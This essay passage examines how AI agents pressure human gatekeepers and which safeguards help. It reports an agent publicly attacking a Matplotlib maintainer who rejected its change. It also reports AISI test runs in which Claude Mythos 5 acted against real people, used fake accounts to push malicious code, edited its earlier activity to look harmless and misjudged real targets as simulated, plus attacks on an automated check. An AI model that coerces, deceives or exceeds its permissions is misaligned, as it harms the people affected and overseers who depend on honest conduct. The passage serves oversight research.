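In the first case, in early 2026, a maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected a change submitted by an autonomous agent. According to a later Anthropic study of similar behaviour, the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. This was closer to coercion than to persuasion, since it tried to punish the maintainer for refusing. The maintainer did not give in, but one who cared more about public criticism might have.

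The second case was more serious. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted.

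In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, then used fake accounts to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

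The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public had also become suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment for examining such code. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish its task, and in some runs faulty instructions had led it to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

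In October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined why the incident had happened. Researchers at the institute replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A gatekeeper who asks an AI whether its request could hurt anyone may therefore get an honest answer that has no effect on what the AI does next.

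AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an OpenAI model, at a higher rate than in two earlier OpenAI models. Every person and project in that test was simulated, so the test shows what the model would try but not whether a human would have yielded. By contrast, Constantin reports that in Anthropic's own replays, newer Claude models began the attack on the software project far less often than Mythos 5 did.

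Both maintainers refused, but two refusals can't show how often people resist, especially since there might have been no incident to report if a maintainer had accepted the malicious code without noticing anything wrong. Neither agent seems to have relied mainly on a good argument. One made a public attack and the other invented supporters. The cases show that an AI will sometimes press a gatekeeper hard, but they reveal little about how well a determined gatekeeper would withstand honest-sounding reasons.

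### Protections that the games left out

In the AI-box games, the gatekeeper decided alone, and the AI player could invent test results or announce that a week had passed. A company can give its gatekeepers actual time to decide, colleagues to consult, independent checks and written criteria, and can hold them accountable for their decisions. Most of the evidence for these protections comes from tests of careless or badly informed approval, in which no AI was arguing for approval, so they may work less well against a persuasive AI.

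Accountability can make people check more. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people work with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. Engineers might still approve a request because they fear being blamed for a blackout. To prevent this, the company can judge them on whether they made the required checks, and promise in writing not to punish a refusal that followed the rules.

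Extra time should help especially against persuasion, because its effects tend to fade, but no known experiment has made people wait before deciding whether to grant an AI a dangerous permission it was asking for. Time is also of limited use if reviewers have no evidence to examine. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw organized facts decided faster than those who read the log, without approving more harmful requests.

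The best evidence on colleagues comes from the nurses who could consult each other and mostly refused to give the drug, though their familiarity with it probably explains part of this. A colleague who hears the case only from the AI is open to the same persuasion as the engineer, so it would be better to ask someone who can look at the grid's instruments before reading the AI's message. The engineer also has to know that the colleague is real. Mythos 5's fake accounts were meant to make it look as if other people supported its code.

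Written criteria work best when they leave nothing to decide in the moment. In Yan's study, the 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, because software enforced them. People who chose "never" might have refused those actions anyway, so the study doesn't show how many bad approvals the rules prevented. But an AI can't argue its way past a rule that software enforces. It would have to persuade someone to change the rule, and the company could require that any change be made in daylight, away from the AI, by someone who isn't on shift. An "ask" rule gives no such protection, because it sends the request to a person the AI can try to persuade.

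A rule that still needs judgement can help if the gatekeeper sees it when deciding. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing reviewers both the log and the user's original limits reduced harmful approvals from 43 to 33 percent. Because reviewers were shown both together, we can't tell how much the limits contributed.

Independent checks have the strongest support, and they address persuasion most directly because the gatekeeper can rely on evidence the AI did not write instead of the AI's own account. Examples include the activity record in that experiment and the isolated environment in which a stranger opened Mythos 5's code. Automated checks also don't get tired. Anthropic's automated checks blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session lasted, while the testers got worse.

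An automated check can still miss bad requests. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples designed to get past it, the check missed 12 percent of them, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Connecting to the power grid's network would certainly be such a change, so the engineer would still have to decide, but the automated check could first screen out many of the bad requests.
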